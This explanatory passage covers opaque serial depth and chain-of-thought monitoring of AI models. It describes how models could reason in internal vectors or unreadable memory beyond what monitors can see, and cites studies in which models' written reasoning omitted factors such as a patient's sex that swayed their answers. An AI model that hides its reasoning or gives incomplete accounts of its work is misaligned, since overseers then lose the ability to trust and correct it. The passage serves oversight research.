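The definition uses the shallowest circuit that computes a given function. It excludes enormous circuits, because a giant lookup table could make any computation look shallow. Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, so the published figures are upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they range from 4,490 for the one-billion-parameter version to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. The bound grew only 2.6-fold while the number of parameters grew 27-fold.

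Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer,

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the width of the network and S is the length of the text. A model with 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a million tokens of text would have a depth of about 8,900, and doubling the text would add only 100. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with written reasoning above 17,000.

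Other designs can do far more unreadable work. In this table, K is the number of reasoning steps:

| Design | Where unreadable steps can build up | Approximate growth of the depth |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with written reasoning | Within one pass | L (log S + log d) |
| Recurrent network | Through the layers and along the text | (L + S) log d |
| Transformer that reasons in internal vectors | Through every reasoning step | K L (log S + log d) |
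| Model with a lasting, unreadable memory | Through everything it has stored and reused | No limit set by L, S or d |

If the model with a depth of 8,900 took 10,000 reasoning steps in internal vectors instead of words, its depth would be about 89 million. It could then complete a very long chain of reasoning without writing anything down, and the argument would no longer hold.

The figures also depend on what counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that drafts a block of text and revises it repeatedly. If people can interpret the drafts, the upper bound on the model's depth is 1.1 times the figure for the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If they cannot, the bound is 608,016, or 28.6 times that figure. Sheffield and colleagues propose a rule for readability that developers can apply before training. Text counts as readable if the model first learned to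 produce it by imitating material that people understand, and if nobody later adds new symbols or turns the text into a code for something else. Text that becomes garbled during ordinary training still counts as readable, so a low figure does not guarantee that anyone can follow what the model writes.

A high figure for depth can also be misleading. Sheffield and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high figure to a flaw in their definition of depth, because that figure comes from long sequences of very small calculations.

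A more fundamental limitation is that opaque serial depth measures only the steps a model takes while running. Training can do much of the work beforehand and store the results, as it did for the chess networks that play at grandmaster level without search. A developer can also train a model to do in a single pass what previously took several written steps. According to Sheffield and colleagues, this leaves the model's opaque serial depth unchanged but gives an overseer less to read. So a later model of the same depth may not need written reasoning for a task that once required it.

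### Whether written reasoning stays informative

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper endorsed by researchers at several AI companies, described reading a model's written reasoning as a promising but possibly fragile way to oversee it. Some later evidence is encouraging. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors did better when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was usually more informative. *Where does hint following and concealment arise* describes tests that gave eleven models hints about the answers to questions. When using a hint required real computation, the models wrote out that computation.

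However, written reasoning can be necessary and still leave out something important. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, compared how often models gave the correct diagnosis with and without one fact about a patient. If a model is right in 50% of runs with the fact and 40% without it, the fact must have influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers it gave with the fact. They counted reasoning as necessary for an answer if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving that answer without reasoning. On a difficult diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that required reasoning, and a clinical detail influenced at least 24%, but the models almost never mentioned either influence.

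Bürger and colleagues expect written reasoning to become reliable when what an overseer is looking for takes many consecutive steps. If they are right, an overseer can expect to see a long plan in the text, but not necessarily a simple bias or motive. For example, a model may need many written steps to interpret laboratory results but only a single pass to take the patient's sex into account.

The trend in the newest models is less favourable for monitoring. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that better text prediction and some design changes let OpenAI's models do more without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase the models' control over what they write. Pachocki and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning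 as they become more intelligent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) also found that models built on better text predictors do more without writing their reasoning down.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, describes press reports that a new design could make Astra's reasoning harder to follow. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues calculate that Astra's computation could still be two or three times as deep as that of OpenAI's other recent models, but they consider it unclear why Astra is harder to monitor.

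Extra depth doesn't always make a model's written reasoning less informative. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested two small models that run the same layers several times in each pass. When the repetitions rose from four to eight, monitors that read only the reasoning did worse in stress tests on logic, science and engineering questions, but about as well as before on the other five tasks. Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that models can be trained to write more informative reasoning, even after their reasoning has become less useful, though how well the gains survive further training is uncertain.

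### Looking inside the agent

Soares and Fallenstein conclude that even extensive testing is not enough for a highly capable system, and that people also need a formal understanding of why it should behave well. They describe an evolutionary search that had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The search instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. Anyone who tested only the output could have approved a circuit that depended on those computers. OpenAI draws a more limited conclusion from Astra, that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning.

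Proof checkers and debate are the best evidence that overseeing an agent doesn't always require understanding it, because they work without any access to its internals. The case for examining the internals is strongest for irreversible actions and for tasks that nobody can specify exactly, where those methods no longer work.

A short description would help an inspector only if it were also quick to use. AlphaZero's rules and training method are short, but nobody can use them to tell which move the finished network will choose without repeating the training. The structure that training stores is much larger. Even if Finzi and colleagues' estimate of 11 gigabytes for a trillion tokens of text is several times too high, the true amount would still be more than anyone could read and keep in mind. Inspectors would need automated tools, and would then have to check the tools' output.

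Even when an agent has a long description, an inspector may need to establish only one of its properties. For example, a simple program can check every entry in the Nim player's huge random table against Bouton's rule and confirm that the player will win from any unsafe position. The inspector can do this without knowing why the table contains one winning move rather than another. But nobody has defined honesty or harmlessness as exactly as Bouton defined a safe position in Nim, so an inspector who could read every part of a capable agent would still have to decide what to look for.
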